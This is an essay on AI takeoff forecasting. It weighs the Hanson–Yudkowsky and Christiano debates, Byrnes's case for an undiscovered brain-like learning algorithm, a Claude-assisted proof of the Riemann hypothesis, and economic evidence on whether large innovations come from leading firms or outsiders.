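Charts of the best score leave out any design that hasn't yet caught up. Suppose the leading design scores 160 and gains 14 points a year, while a new one from a small laboratory scores 100 and gains 34. The new design doesn't affect the record for three years, until both reach 202. The record then rises more than twice as fast, but without a jump. If the laboratory keeps its work secret for one more year, the public sees a model 20 points above the old trend, a score that trend would have taken about 17 more months to reach. The record jumps even though the new design improved steadily. A long run of smooth records from large language models is therefore weak evidence that no such rival exists.

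Leading companies also hold models back. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and plotted the capabilities of the company's models over time, including three that were better than any it had released. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the line became about twice as steep around October 2025. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors.) METR attributes most of the change to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research.

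Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* acknowledges that the public models alone could fit a single step up at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. That explanation no longer works when the unreleased models are included. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits well. In that version, part of what METR counted as faster progress was one unusually good model.

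## Does general AI need one big idea or many small ones?

Past progress can't show how many new ideas general AI still needs. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this for half of 2008 on the blog they then shared, and again publicly in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. By then they also disagreed about how much power the first team to set off an "intelligence explosion" would gain. Yudkowsky, unlike Hanson, expected that team to control far more of the world than the pioneers of farming or industry had.

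### The 2008–2011 debate

In a summary on Overcoming Bias, Hanson set out what it would take for one team to win so completely:

1. Many powerful insights into thinking in general remain undiscovered. Insights about particular subjects, such as chess or chemistry, don't count.
2. An AI built around one such insight could find the next one faster than all the other research teams put together.
3. After a few rounds, the AI would think so well that it could learn more than the rest of the world knows within weeks, even if it started out knowing almost nothing.

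Yudkowsky also argued in 2008 that rivals would struggle to copy the improvements, because every research project used its own architecture. That argument holds up poorly now because most leading systems are transformers, so a better optimizer or attention layer will often work in a competitor's model too.

Hanson attacked the first premise by extending his 1998 argument for many small improvements, adding that more widely useful innovations are rarer. Intelligence covers almost every mental task, so an insight that improves all of it should be extremely rare. Fast chips and easily copied software wouldn't put one team ahead either, since every team has them.

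The transformer is some evidence against this argument. Developers now use this one design for text, images, speech and computer code, and it appeared only six years after the Jane Street debate. But Hanson also said that widely useful innovations usually need many small supporting ones, and the transformer needed fast parallel chips, good optimizers and a huge amount of text.

Besides citing the "usual lore" about rearranged architectures, Hanson argued from history. Whatever first set humans apart didn't immediately allow a larger population to survive, but it made the population that could survive grow faster. He saw the same pattern in farming and industry, and concluded that the key each time was a better way to spread innovations. If so, the changes that made human brains special must have helped mainly with spreading ideas. Three cases are a thin basis for a forecast about AI, but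 they suggest that a major historical change needn't begin with a large improvement in thinking.

Hanson also relied on Lenat, who had concluded from EURISKO that AI programs learned slowly because they knew so little. Hanson therefore thought Cyc, Lenat's hand-built collection of common knowledge, was promising. Yudkowsky thought it was hopeless, and he was right, since today's leading systems learn from text and don't use Cyc. But Yudkowsky was less accurate about hardware. He guessed that a 2008 desktop computer could run a mind about as capable as a person's, and he expected better algorithms to matter much more than extra computing power. Developers have needed enormous increases in computing power.

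### What the human mind suggests

Yudkowsky's evidence for undiscovered insights came mostly from people and chimpanzees. Hanson had an answer to each point.

| Yudkowsky's reason | Hanson's reply |
|---|---|
| People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, which suggests a common factor | Able people may tend to have children together, abilities may support each other, or brain chemistry may affect everything at once |
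| People make many specific errors in reasoning | Every mind trades accuracy for speed and cost, and cheaper computing will improve accuracy without a new architecture |
| Humans completely dominate chimpanzees | Humans accumulate insights through culture, helped by language, free hands and a wider range |
| Chimpanzees can't work as scientists | Many people couldn't either, and nobody has shown that their brains lack a special feature |
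| The invention of science brought progress in many different fields | Science needed enough people in contact with each other, and brains didn't change |
| Researchers who aim for general AI concentrate on architecture | They are a small group, and most AI researchers collect small insights |

The reply about reasoning errors has held up well. Reasoning models make fewer mistakes than earlier models largely because they use more computation on each answer, and their underlying networks are much the same.

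The gap between humans and chimpanzees is harder to explain without one big idea. The two species separated recently by evolutionary standards, yet only humans built cities and computers. If a small biological change made that difference, a small change to an AI design might have a similarly large effect. Hanson thought culture could explain the gap without any big insight into brain design. Once a species' language is good enough, discoveries accumulate instead of mostly dying with the discoverer, so a slight improvement in communication could eventually make a vast difference.

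This explanation leaves open what allowed humans to develop language. But if it is even partly right, AI has already had much of the benefit. A language model learns from a large share of what people have written, so it doesn't have to cross the threshold that chimpanzees never reached.

### AlphaGo Zero

In 2017 Yudkowsky found what he considered strong new evidence in AlphaGo Zero, which learned to play Go without human games and beat earlier versions of AlphaGo that had learned from them. According to a 2018 blog post by Hanson, Yudkowsky stressed that the program had thrown away everything people knew about Go and improved very quickly. That seemed to contradict Hanson's view that AI would be slow to develop because it has to reproduce so much human knowledge.

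Hanson compared it to a big earthquake. He said a single big earthquake shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how often they happen, although two in a row would be stronger evidence.

How much one case should matter depends on how surprising it is. Suppose a jump like AlphaGo Zero happens in 10% of years if AI progress is unusually lumpy, and in 2% of years if it isn't. Seeing at least one such jump in a decade multiplies the odds that progress is unusually lumpy by about 3.6, and seeing at least two multiplies them by about 16. With these invented numbers, Hanson is right that the second jump matters more, but he gives the first too little weight.

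The transformer, which also appeared in 2017 and brought a very large efficiency gain, may already have been a second large advance. But Google published the design and its rivals copied it. A large advance therefore needn't leave one team far ahead, which was the outcome Hanson most doubted.

Go was also unusually easy to learn without human knowledge. Its rules are simple and exact, so a program can play itself millions of times and always find out who won. By Yudkowsky's own account, Hanson replied to the AlphaGo Zero argument that such systems were still narrow and that things would change as they became general. The most general systems since then have relied heavily on human writing, as Hanson would have expected.

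Yudkowsky has since remarked on how little architectural complexity modern AI needed. This supports his old view that intelligence doesn't require thousands of hand-built parts. It fits less well with the idea that progress depends on a series of deep architectural insights, because much of the improvement came from giving a fairly simple design more data and compute.

### Can citations measure lumpiness?

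In the same post, Hanson proposed using citations, rather than striking examples, to test how lumpy progress in machine learning is. A large advance should attract more citations than a small one, so if progress is much lumpier in machine learning than in other fields, a few machine learning papers should have an unusually large share of the field's citations.

He pointed to a review in *Science* reporting that most disciplines have almost the same distribution of citations. To compare them, researchers divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. The results fall close to a single lognormal curve, meaning their logarithms roughly follow a bell curve. Published fits put the variance of those logarithms at about 1.3. On such a curve, the top fifth of papers receive about 62% of all citations and the top 1% about 12%. If machine learning had twice the variance, its top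 1% would receive about 24%.

Hanson expected recent machine learning to look ordinary, but he didn't show a separate curve for it. If citations track the size of an advance, the data he cited make it less likely that fields differ greatly in lumpiness.

That condition is doubtful. The review also explains that papers with many citations tend to attract more, because researchers keep finding them in other papers' references. This process could produce a similar curve in every field, however large the underlying advances are. Hanson considered the related possibility that citations might follow a paper's rank within its field. The best paper of the year would then receive about the same share of citations whether it was a major advance or only slightly better than the next. He thought this would be a surprising coincidence, but it is easier to believe given that highly cited papers tend to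 attract more citations.

A reader of the post raised another problem, which is that a technology can arrive in a jump even if every scientific contribution to it is small. With the first nuclear bomb, many separate improvements each left the largest possible nuclear explosion at zero, but together they raised it to 22 kilotons.

### Wouldn't somebody have found it already?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who debated Yudkowsky in 2021, argues from competition rather than from the history of innovation in general. A much better AI design would be worth a fortune, and thousands of skilled people with billions of dollars are looking for one. When so many people compete, someone usually achieves a large gain soon after it becomes possible, often in a crude form first. So before anyone builds an AI with an overwhelming advantage, somebody else will probably have built one that is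 slightly worse.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, is one of the main critics of this argument. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he concedes that very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have happened many years earlier. His exceptions include wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions.

How crowded a field is depends on where one draws its boundary. Many companies competed to sell luggage, but hardly anyone was trying to put wheels on suitcases. AI is also extremely crowded, but most of its researchers work on systems within the same paradigm. Suppose a new design would take 5,000 researcher-years to find. It would take 10,000 people about six months, but if only 1% of them were looking, it would take 50 years.

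This objection is easy to overuse, because almost any discovery seems to come from a neglected area if the area is defined narrowly enough afterwards. A critic of Christiano should name the neglected area in advance. Byrnes does name one, the learning algorithm of the human brain, which he thinks is the missing design. But he also says that people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand that algorithm, so the area is hardly neglected. The algorithm may simply be very hard to work out, in which case its discovery could still be far off. The recent investment in neolabs also makes Christiano's argument somewhat stronger, since more people are now paid to look outside the current paradigm.

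### The brain as proof of a missing algorithm

Byrnes has a demanding definition of general AI. His example is a system that could write a business plan, found a company and build it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. He doesn't think large language models will ever do this, however much developers add to them, but some algorithm must be able to, because people can.

His argument has five steps:

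1. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is a nearly uniform learning system and the main source of human intelligence. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and it learns language, vision and planning from a random start.
2. The design has to fit in the human genome, and it needed little evolution after the split from chimpanzees, so it must be fairly simple.
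3. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of how it works, and none of them has produced a simulation with modern practical uses. The algorithm therefore remains undiscovered.
4. It needs very little computing power. Byrnes guesses that a single gaming chip could train and run an AI at human level.
5. Once an AI of this kind does anything impressive, only 0 to 30 person-years of research will separate it from superintelligence, which can figure things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field.

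The limit in the second step is loose. The human genome's three billion or so letters can hold nearly 800 megabytes of information. Only part of that concerns the brain, but the code for a basic transformer fits on a few pages. One of Byrnes's readers pointed out that the genome could easily hold 20 separate innovations. Evolution keeps changes that are useful at the time, so each innovation probably helped before the next one arrived. Engineers who rediscovered only some of them might build a limited general AI and then need years to find the rest.

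Another reader replied that engineers may find the parts in a different order. Steam engines developed gradually from cruder machines that worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. This is a good answer if researchers copy the brain closely, but less convincing if they borrow one idea at a time and add each to an existing AI system, as developers usually do.

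The third step also has critics. One reader quotes Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and AI, as saying that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The reader also notes that several alternatives to the transformer perform about as well as it does, but not much better, which suggests that further gains will come mainly from scale. But those alternatives all learn mostly by predicting text, so their training method may impose a shared limit that the brain might not have.

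### How much computing power would it take?

Byrnes expects his new kind of AI to need less than a thousandth of the training compute of language models from 2022. GPT-4 used about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, and a thousandth of that is about $2 \times 10^{22}$. Another estimate in the discussion is that a human brain performs roughly $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations over a lifetime. That is 15 times as many, but running them on computers would still have cost only about $200,000 in 2025.

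If either figure is right, tens of thousands of organisations could afford to train such a system, but the cost would be higher at first. Greenblatt, replying under *Foom & Doom 1*, expects early versions of a new paradigm to be much less efficient than the brain, perhaps by a factor of 1,000. Based on the lifetime estimate, such a version would need $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train, 15 times as many as GPT-4. The first organisation able to run it would therefore probably have a very large data centre, and could run it long before anyone trained a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

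### From the first success to superintelligence

The claim of 0 to 30 person-years is the boldest part of the case. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario which assumes that language models lead to superintelligence, estimates that crossing the same gap would take millions of person-years.

Byrnes thinks the difference comes from imitation. Language models reached a useful level quickly by copying how people write, but he expects them to have trouble going far beyond what people already know. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026), he argued that imitation is still the main source of their abilities. An AI that learned like a brain would have to work things out for itself. His example of what imitation misses is children who grow up without a grammatical language and invent one together, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with sign language. An AI that could reach human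 level by working things out for itself would already have solved nearly every problem that might stop it from going further.

His model for this is AlphaZero, which was hard to bring up to the level of a skilled player but then needed little further research to become far better than any human. Greenblatt draws a different lesson from the same games, because chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the human range, and some got quite close to the top with the help of human games and advice. Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled player to one far above the best human takes about 30 to 300 times as much compute. Even if this takes little research, the increase in compute isn't trivial when the first version already fills a data centre.

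Greenblatt also expects developers to combine the new algorithm with language models, which would make early versions useful sooner and spread the gains over a longer period. Byrnes doubts that this would help. A person who heard something they didn't understand would ask what it meant, while a system trained to imitate might just start saying it too. Byrnes thinks this habit would interfere with understanding.

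The example is less decisive than it looks. Developers could let a new kind of AI learn facts from a language model without making it repeat everything it hears, or they could use the old model for some tasks and the new one for others. AlphaGo learned from human games before it improved through self-play, which shows that imitation can be a useful starting point even for a system that later moves beyond it. No one knows whether the brain's algorithm would combine with other methods as easily.

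The strongest objection concerns what "simple" means. Greenblatt says someone could explain the core of a modern language model in a 30-page guide, yet developing these models took many years. A short description of the final design leaves out the failed experiments needed to find it.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) argues that a long series of better algorithms contributed less to the improvement of language models than people think. He estimates that, apart from the transformer and one correction to the balance of model size and data, better learning algorithms have increased training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He attributes much of the remaining improvement to better data, cheaper hardware and engineering that made full use of new chips.

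He checked this against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that the roughly 600-fold saving might divide up like this:

| Source | Possible saving |
|---|---|
| Better data | 8-fold |
| Cheaper hardware | 6-fold |
| Better learning algorithms | 5-fold |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5-fold |

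Byrnes acknowledges that the split is a plausible guess. If it is roughly right, then soon after adopting transformers, researchers got fairly close to the best efficiency they could achieve with them. Byrnes associates this view of machine learning with Christiano but draws the opposite conclusion from it. Christiano expects few large gains to be left because people quickly exploit what they find. Byrnes expects people to exploit a new paradigm just as quickly, so that it will go from obscure to extremely powerful before most of the world notices. They disagree mainly about whether a much better design remains to be found, and less about how fast researchers refine a design.

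The essay supports only part of the claim about person-years. It measures how much less it costs to train a model of a given quality, but the disputed claim is about how much work it takes to get from a first impressive model to a far better one. For language models, that has taken a lot of work on data and post-training. Byrnes replies that an AI that learns like a brain wouldn't rely on such data and would be cheap enough to test quickly. Both assumptions come from his theory of the brain, so the history of language models can't confirm them. He also calls the historical comparison weak evidence either way.

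### The Riemann hypothesis

Byrnes argued in 2025 that a reward doesn't guarantee a discovery, using the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function closely tied to the prime numbers. Anyone who proved it could expect lasting fame and a $1 million prize, yet nobody had. He added that a hard problem need not have a complicated solution, because many proofs look elegant in hindsight.

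On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, independent mathematicians announced the next day that several proof-checkers had confirmed it.

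The example is better history now than when Byrnes chose it, because generations of brilliant people had missed a proof that did exist. The proof may not have needed a new branch of mathematics. The neuroscientist Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that mathematicians have so far not found one in it, although in March the mathematician Terence Tao had expected either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. Zador sorted the proof's steps by subject and found them spread over the equivalent of 12 fields. In 29% of cases where one step used another, the two belonged to different fields. That looks more like recombination than a single insight.

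In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026), however, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard says it is too early to tell how much of the proof is deep new theory and how much uses existing techniques. Zador's count may be too high, because Alpöge has acknowledged that the original code contains many unnecessary developments.

Byrnes's remark about elegance has also held up. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that within five days, a team at Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof to about 76,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo explained the central argument in 15 steps, which link prime numbers to elliptic curves and other well-studied objects, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. On 2 December, the Berkeley mathematician Olga Holtz published the core of the proof in six pages,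 according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). A complete explanation is still much longer, but the main idea is far simpler than the first version suggested.

The proof counts against another part of his argument. Byrnes had said that even if companies spent billions of dollars on the Riemann hypothesis, they might not solve it. They spent the money on general-purpose AI instead, and that was enough to solve it. Progress was also abrupt. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an attempt at the hypothesis that had failed by August, three months before the proof.

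He had also predicted that language models would help to find the next paradigm only in the way search engines and software libraries do. Claude did much more than that here. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the work towards certain approaches while Claude proposed and developed arguments, and that Claude was far ahead of him by the end. If there is a simple learning algorithm still to be found, a language model now seems much more likely to find it than it did in 2025.

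This doesn't refute the rest of his case. Byrnes wrote that he wasn't sure it mattered who found the new paradigm, because his main worry was what would happen afterwards. Searching for a learning algorithm is also harder to automate than searching for a proof. Mathematicians knew exactly which statement they wanted to prove, and Lean could reject every faulty step. Nobody has an exact specification of general AI, and a promising algorithm can fail in a small test for reasons unrelated to the idea.

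The proof also gives reason to be cautious about expert opinions on what is missing. About five weeks before it appeared, Tao said that the Riemann hypothesis needed something beyond current AI, and suggested that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has made a similar kind of judgment about general AI. He thinks there is about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

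His estimate falls between the two camps, giving the incremental path about an even chance of being enough by itself. If an idea is missing, it might be an addition to language models, as reasoning training was, rather than a replacement for them. It may be hard to tell afterwards whether he was right. The Riemann proof was 17 million lines long in November and had a six-page explanation in December. The first general AI could likewise look like a collection of small improvements until researchers remove the parts it doesn't need and find that most of its ability came from one idea.

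## Do large changes usually come from outside the leading organisations?

If general AI needs another big idea, the leading companies have the most researchers and computing power to look for it. But unlike most outsiders, they also have products that a new design could make worthless.

### Why a leader might hold back

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that a monopoly can have less reason to innovate than a newcomer. Suppose a new design would earn its owner 100 and make the old design worthless. A newcomer who develops it gains 100. A monopolist who already earns 60 from the old design gains only 40. Economists call this the replacement effect, because part of the monopolist's new profit only replaces the old profit.

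The effect matters a lot for risky projects. If the research costs 30, a newcomer breaks even with a 30% chance of success, but the leader needs a 75% chance. Outsiders already have a reason to gamble when only the best result counts, and this gives them another.

However, Arrow's leader is unusually safe because, as Gilbert (2006) explains in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, Arrow assumed a monopoly with no competition and a permanent exclusive right to the invention. Leading AI companies have neither. If a leader sees an even chance that someone else will introduce the design anyway, it can expect only 30 from its old business, so it gains 70 by moving first. A leader might also sell the old and new products side by side. If together they would earn 170, the leader gains 110, more than the newcomer does. A company that could combine a new design with its language models might be in this position.

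In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued that a leader will often pay more than a newcomer for a new design, to keep rivals out. Suppose the new design is better than the old one, but not by enough to drive the old one from the market. If the leader gets the new design, it keeps the whole market and earns 100. If a newcomer gets it, competition lowers prices, and the newcomer earns 50 while the leader earns 20. The leader would therefore pay up to 80 for the design, and the newcomer only 50. On this reasoning, even a leader that is worse at research may outspend its rivals.

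*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* models research as predictable and finds that a tiny lead is then enough to keep a rival out of the race. Large changes of design are much less predictable. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, found that when the outcome of research is uncertain, the leader invests less than a challenger and wins less than half the time. The argument is clearest for an innovation that would wipe out the old product, because the leader keeps earning its old profits until somebody succeeds and so has less reason to hurry.

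An example shows how large this effect might be. A leader and a newcomer race for a prize of 100, and the loser gets nothing. Until one of them wins, the leader earns 6 a year, which would be worth 60 at a 10% interest rate if it lasted forever. Each company can buy a yearly chance $x$ of success for $250x^2$ a year. If both choose their best level of spending, the leader spends about 3.7 a year and the newcomer about 5.6, which gives the newcomer a modest advantage: it wins 55% of the time. If better chips or researchers made the leader's research a quarter cheaper, the two would be about even.

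### Why a leader might not notice

Leading organisations can also miss changes that they have good reason to make. In 1990 the management researchers Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark described this problem among companies making the machines that print circuit patterns on chips. A different company led each of five generations of the machines, although most of the parts were familiar.

Henderson and Clark argued that companies organise their teams and habits around the way a product's parts fit together. They can easily adopt a better part, but they may not notice when familiar parts need to work together differently. Engineers at Kasper Instruments, an established competitor of Canon, thought Canon's new machine was just a copy of their own. They had overlooked how much Canon had changed the way the parts interacted.

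The transformer was this kind of change, since nearly all its parts were already known, but it came from a leading company. AI developers may be less prone to the problem because they can rearrange a program and test it in days, while a new machine takes much longer to build.

Clayton Christensen's theory of disruption, from his 1997 book *The Innovator's Dilemma*, emphasises the role of customers. In his best-known case, computer disk drives, established companies were good at difficult improvements that their customers wanted, but they neglected smaller drives, which at first held too little data for those customers. Newcomers sold the small drives to makers of smaller computers and improved them until they could take over the main market. A new AI design might develop in the same way, perhaps in robots, while it still does badly on the tests that language models pass.

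The main criticism is that Christensen's cases may not be typical. In 2015 Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh asked experts about 77 of them and found that only seven had all four main features of his theory. Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (2016), in *How Destructive is Innovation?*, also warn that case studies may not represent the wider economy, and tried to measure the whole economy instead.

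### How much growth comes from newcomers

Nobody has a record of every innovation, so Garcia-Macia and colleagues inferred the sources of growth from employment at private US businesses outside farming between 1983 and 2013. In their model, a company that improves its own product usually adds a few workers. One that takes over a rival's product grows a lot, and the rival shrinks sharply. If most changes in employment are small, most growth probably comes from companies improving what they already sell.

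They counted a company as a newcomer for its first five years. The table shows their estimates of where growth in productivity came from.

| Source of growth | 1983–1993 | 1993–2003 | 2003–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established companies improving their own products | 59.1% | 63.5% | 72.7% |
| Established companies displacing others' products | 8.4% | 13.6% | 6.6% |
| Newcomers displacing others' products | 19.1% | 14.4% | 16.1% |
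| Newcomers introducing new kinds of product | 13.4% | 8.6% | 4.6% |

Newcomers contributed about a third of the growth in the first decade and a fifth in the last. The split between companies' own improvements and displacement is less certain. When Garcia-Macia and colleagues adjusted the figures for 2003–2013 using productivity data from manufacturing, the share from displacement rose from 23% to 49%, and the share from improvements fell to 41%.

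Displacement also mattered more during a technology boom. In information and communications technology, productivity grew by 11.8% a year in the first decade, 26.4% in the second and 10.0% in the third. Displacement accounted for 17%, 36% and 15% of that growth. AI may be going through a similar boom, but the method assumes steady growth within each decade, so it may work badly for a sector that changes this fast.

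These figures are weak evidence about who makes the largest leaps, because the model assumes that companies improve a product by the same amount, on average, whether they are displacing a rival's product or working on their own. In the first decade the average improvement was 7.5%. Jo and Kim (2026) use a model in which each displacement brings a larger improvement, which seems more realistic for a new paradigm.

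Akcigit and Kerr (2018), in *Growth through Heterogeneous Innovations*, studied 23,927 US companies that obtained at least one patent between 1982 and 1997. They called a patent internal if at least half of the earlier patents it cited belonged to the same company, and external otherwise. External patents later received more citations from other companies, so they probably represented larger advances.

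Akcigit and Kerr estimated that established companies produced 54.5% of growth through external innovations and 19.8% through internal ones, while newcomers produced the remaining 25.7%. If newcomers' innovations are counted as external, established companies supplied about two-thirds of the growth from external innovation, the more influential kind.

That leaves a much smaller role for companies' own improvements than the employment data suggest. The two studies define their categories differently and cover different companies, since most shops and restaurants never apply for a patent. But both estimate the newcomers' share to be between a fifth and a third.

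Larger companies had slightly more difficulty making big advances. As a company grows from 17 to 370 employees, the share of its patents in the most-cited tenth falls by about one percentage point, from an average of around 10%. Akcigit and Kerr's model suggests that a major innovation costs 25% more for a company larger than 90% of the others than for one of median size.

Neither study's categories exactly match the distinction between leaders and outsiders. Both studies classify a large, old company as established when it enters a new field, although it is an outsider there.

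### Do small teams make bigger changes?

Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, looked at teams instead of companies. They analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014, using an index based on what later work cites. If $n_i$ later works cite only the paper in question, $n_j$ cite both the paper and its sources, and $n_k$ cite only the sources, the index is

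$$D = \frac{n_i - n_j}{n_i + n_j + n_k}$$

A score near 1 means later researchers treat the paper as a fresh start, and a score near −1 means they see it as a continuation of earlier work.

Small teams scored higher on the disruption index. 8.6% of single-author papers were in the most disruptive 5%, compared with 1.4% of papers by teams of ten. As team size rose from one to 50, papers fell by 70 percentile points on the index, software by 50 and patents by 30. The pattern held in 90% of disciplines, but engineering and computer science were consistent exceptions. Researchers in those fields often publish in conference proceedings, which the database of papers left out, so the result is not a good guide to AI.

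The finding that smaller teams are more disruptive may not hold for other sciences either. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, show that the disruption index falls as a paper cites more sources, and larger teams cite more sources. Suppose 60 later works cite only a certain paper, 20 cite both it and its sources, and 20 cite only the sources. The paper scores 0.40. If it had cited a few more sources, 15 of the 60 might also cite one of those, and another 100 works might cite the added sources but not the paper. The score would drop to 0.05, although the discovery is the same.

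When Huang and Xie randomly deleted sources until teams of all sizes had similar reference lists, larger teams scored as more disruptive. They got the same result with a new index that compares a paper with one source at a time. This index was also better at identifying recognised breakthroughs, such as Nobel Prize-winning work. Prize-winning papers had 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for similar papers from the same fields and decades.

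Other researchers are more cautious. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, found that team size made very little difference, and that the effect turned positive for papers with eight or more authors. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) treats the question as unsettled. Huang and Xie's correction also applies only to papers, so small teams may still have an advantage in patents and software.

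A small team can be part of a leading organisation. The transformer paper had eight authors, nearly all of whom worked at Google.

### Who made AI's biggest changes?

AI has had few large changes, but people know a lot about each. The modern period began with AlexNet, a neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012. AlexNet's five best guesses did not include the right answer for 15.3% of images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Most competitors still relied on visual features that people had designed by hand.

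| Turning point | Who made it | Who first exploited it on a large scale | Was the inventor an outsider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto | Google, which bought their small company in 2013 | Yes |
| Transformer, 2017 | Google | OpenAI, although Google also used it in its search engine | No |
| Large-scale language models, 2019–2020 | OpenAI, with GPT-2 and GPT-3 | OpenAI, with ChatGPT in 2022 | Debatable |
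| Reasoning training, 2024 | OpenAI, with o1 | OpenAI, soon followed by its competitors | No |

AlexNet and the transformer were each invented at one organisation and exploited mainly by another. AlexNet came from the University of Toronto, and Google bought its inventors' company in 2013. Google researchers invented the transformer in 2017, but OpenAI made better use of it.

The replacement effect explains the second case fairly well. It didn't stop Google from inventing the transformer, which improved the company's own translation system. But a chatbot that answered questions directly could threaten the advertisements beside Google's search results. Google announced its LaMDA chatbot in 2021 but didn't open a chatbot to the general public until 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google executives gave a different reason for the delay, saying that wrong answers would do more harm to a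 large company's reputation than to a small one's. Under either explanation, being the leader seems to have slowed Google's product more than its research.

Reasoning training is harder to credit to one organisation. In 2022 Google researchers showed that language models solved more problems when prompted with examples of step-by-step reasoning. Researchers at Stanford and Google then trained a model on its own successful reasoning. OpenAI released the first major product built on reasoning training and kept most of the details secret. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, published a method for a comparable model in January 2025.

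How many of these changes came from outside depends on the definition of an outsider. OpenAI was much smaller than Google when it began to scale up language models, but Microsoft invested $1 billion in it in 2019 and built the supercomputer that trained GPT-3. Outsiders made two of the four changes if OpenAI still counted as one in 2020, and only one if it didn't. Even the Toronto group was only partly outside. It had little money and no product, but Hinton had been a leading neural network researcher for decades.

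Acquisitions make it even harder to classify a change as coming from inside or outside. DeepMind was an independent startup in 2013 when it showed that a neural network could learn to play Atari games from the screen. Google bought it in 2014, so AlphaGo came from inside a leading company in 2016, although much of the expertise had come from outside.

There are also far more outsiders than leaders. Suppose a field has five leading groups and 95 others, and each side makes two breakthroughs. Half of the breakthroughs come from outside, but each leading group is 19 times as likely to make one as each outside group. Someone who wants to know where the next large change will come from should therefore watch both, although a leader is probably the better choice for a bet on a single organisation.

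### The Wright brothers as a model for AI

In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about whether the Wright brothers are a good model for how general AI might arrive. The brothers ran a bicycle business, and in December 1903 they made the first controlled, powered flight in an aeroplane. Nine days earlier, an aircraft built by Samuel Langley had crashed into the Potomac River. Langley was the head of the Smithsonian Institution and had $50,000 from the US War Department.

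The story seems to favour Yudkowsky, who thinks a small group can discover something important that everyone else has missed. But Christiano argued that few people were working on aeroplanes because the first ones were worth so little. They had to become much better before they mattered, and by then aviation was turning into an industry. He thinks people crowd into a field once it becomes valuable. On this view, an outsider might build the first weak version of a new kind of AI, but many companies would be improving it before it changed the world.

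Yudkowsky agreed that inventions often take a lot of work, but he said Christiano's conclusion needed further assumptions. If a decisive AI takes $100 billion to build, for example, Christiano also has to assume that several groups will spend $10 billion first, and that $10 billion already buys much of the benefit. Yudkowsky added that a team of core researchers often gains little from growing much beyond 50 people.

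Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, objected that no general law requires the first version of a technology to be weak. The first aeroplane was feeble because of the physics of flight, while nuclear physics meant that even the earliest atomic bombs could destroy a city. On this view, what the first general AI can do depends on how intelligence works, and the history of other inventions is little help in predicting it.

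Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the history was still a reasonable place to start. If one technology in 20 had a large effect as soon as it appeared, he would give AI about a 5% chance of doing the same, and raise that estimate only for a specific reason. The new physics behind the atomic bomb would have been such a reason, but he didn't see anything comparable in AI.

AlexNet fits neither model neatly. Like the Wright brothers, its inventors were a small group with cheap equipment, in their case two graphics chips made for video games. Unlike the first aeroplane, AlexNet was better than its rivals from the start. But large companies still had to work for years before image recognition became part of everyday products, much as Christiano would expect.

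Christiano accepted that surprises can happen, but said that as a field grows, they come mainly from large private projects that work for a while without telling anyone. Today's best-funded neolabs could be such projects, and so could secret research inside the leading companies.

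## What are today's outside laboratories betting on?

Neolabs are among the best-funded outside organisations in AI, but most have no product to sell. The Economist counted 29 neolabs that had raised $23 billion in total; fewer than 35% of them had released a commercial product and slightly more than half had published code, according to Singh. Radical Ventures' *The rise of the NeoLab* gives a wider count of more than 40 neolabs and $40 billion raised over three years.

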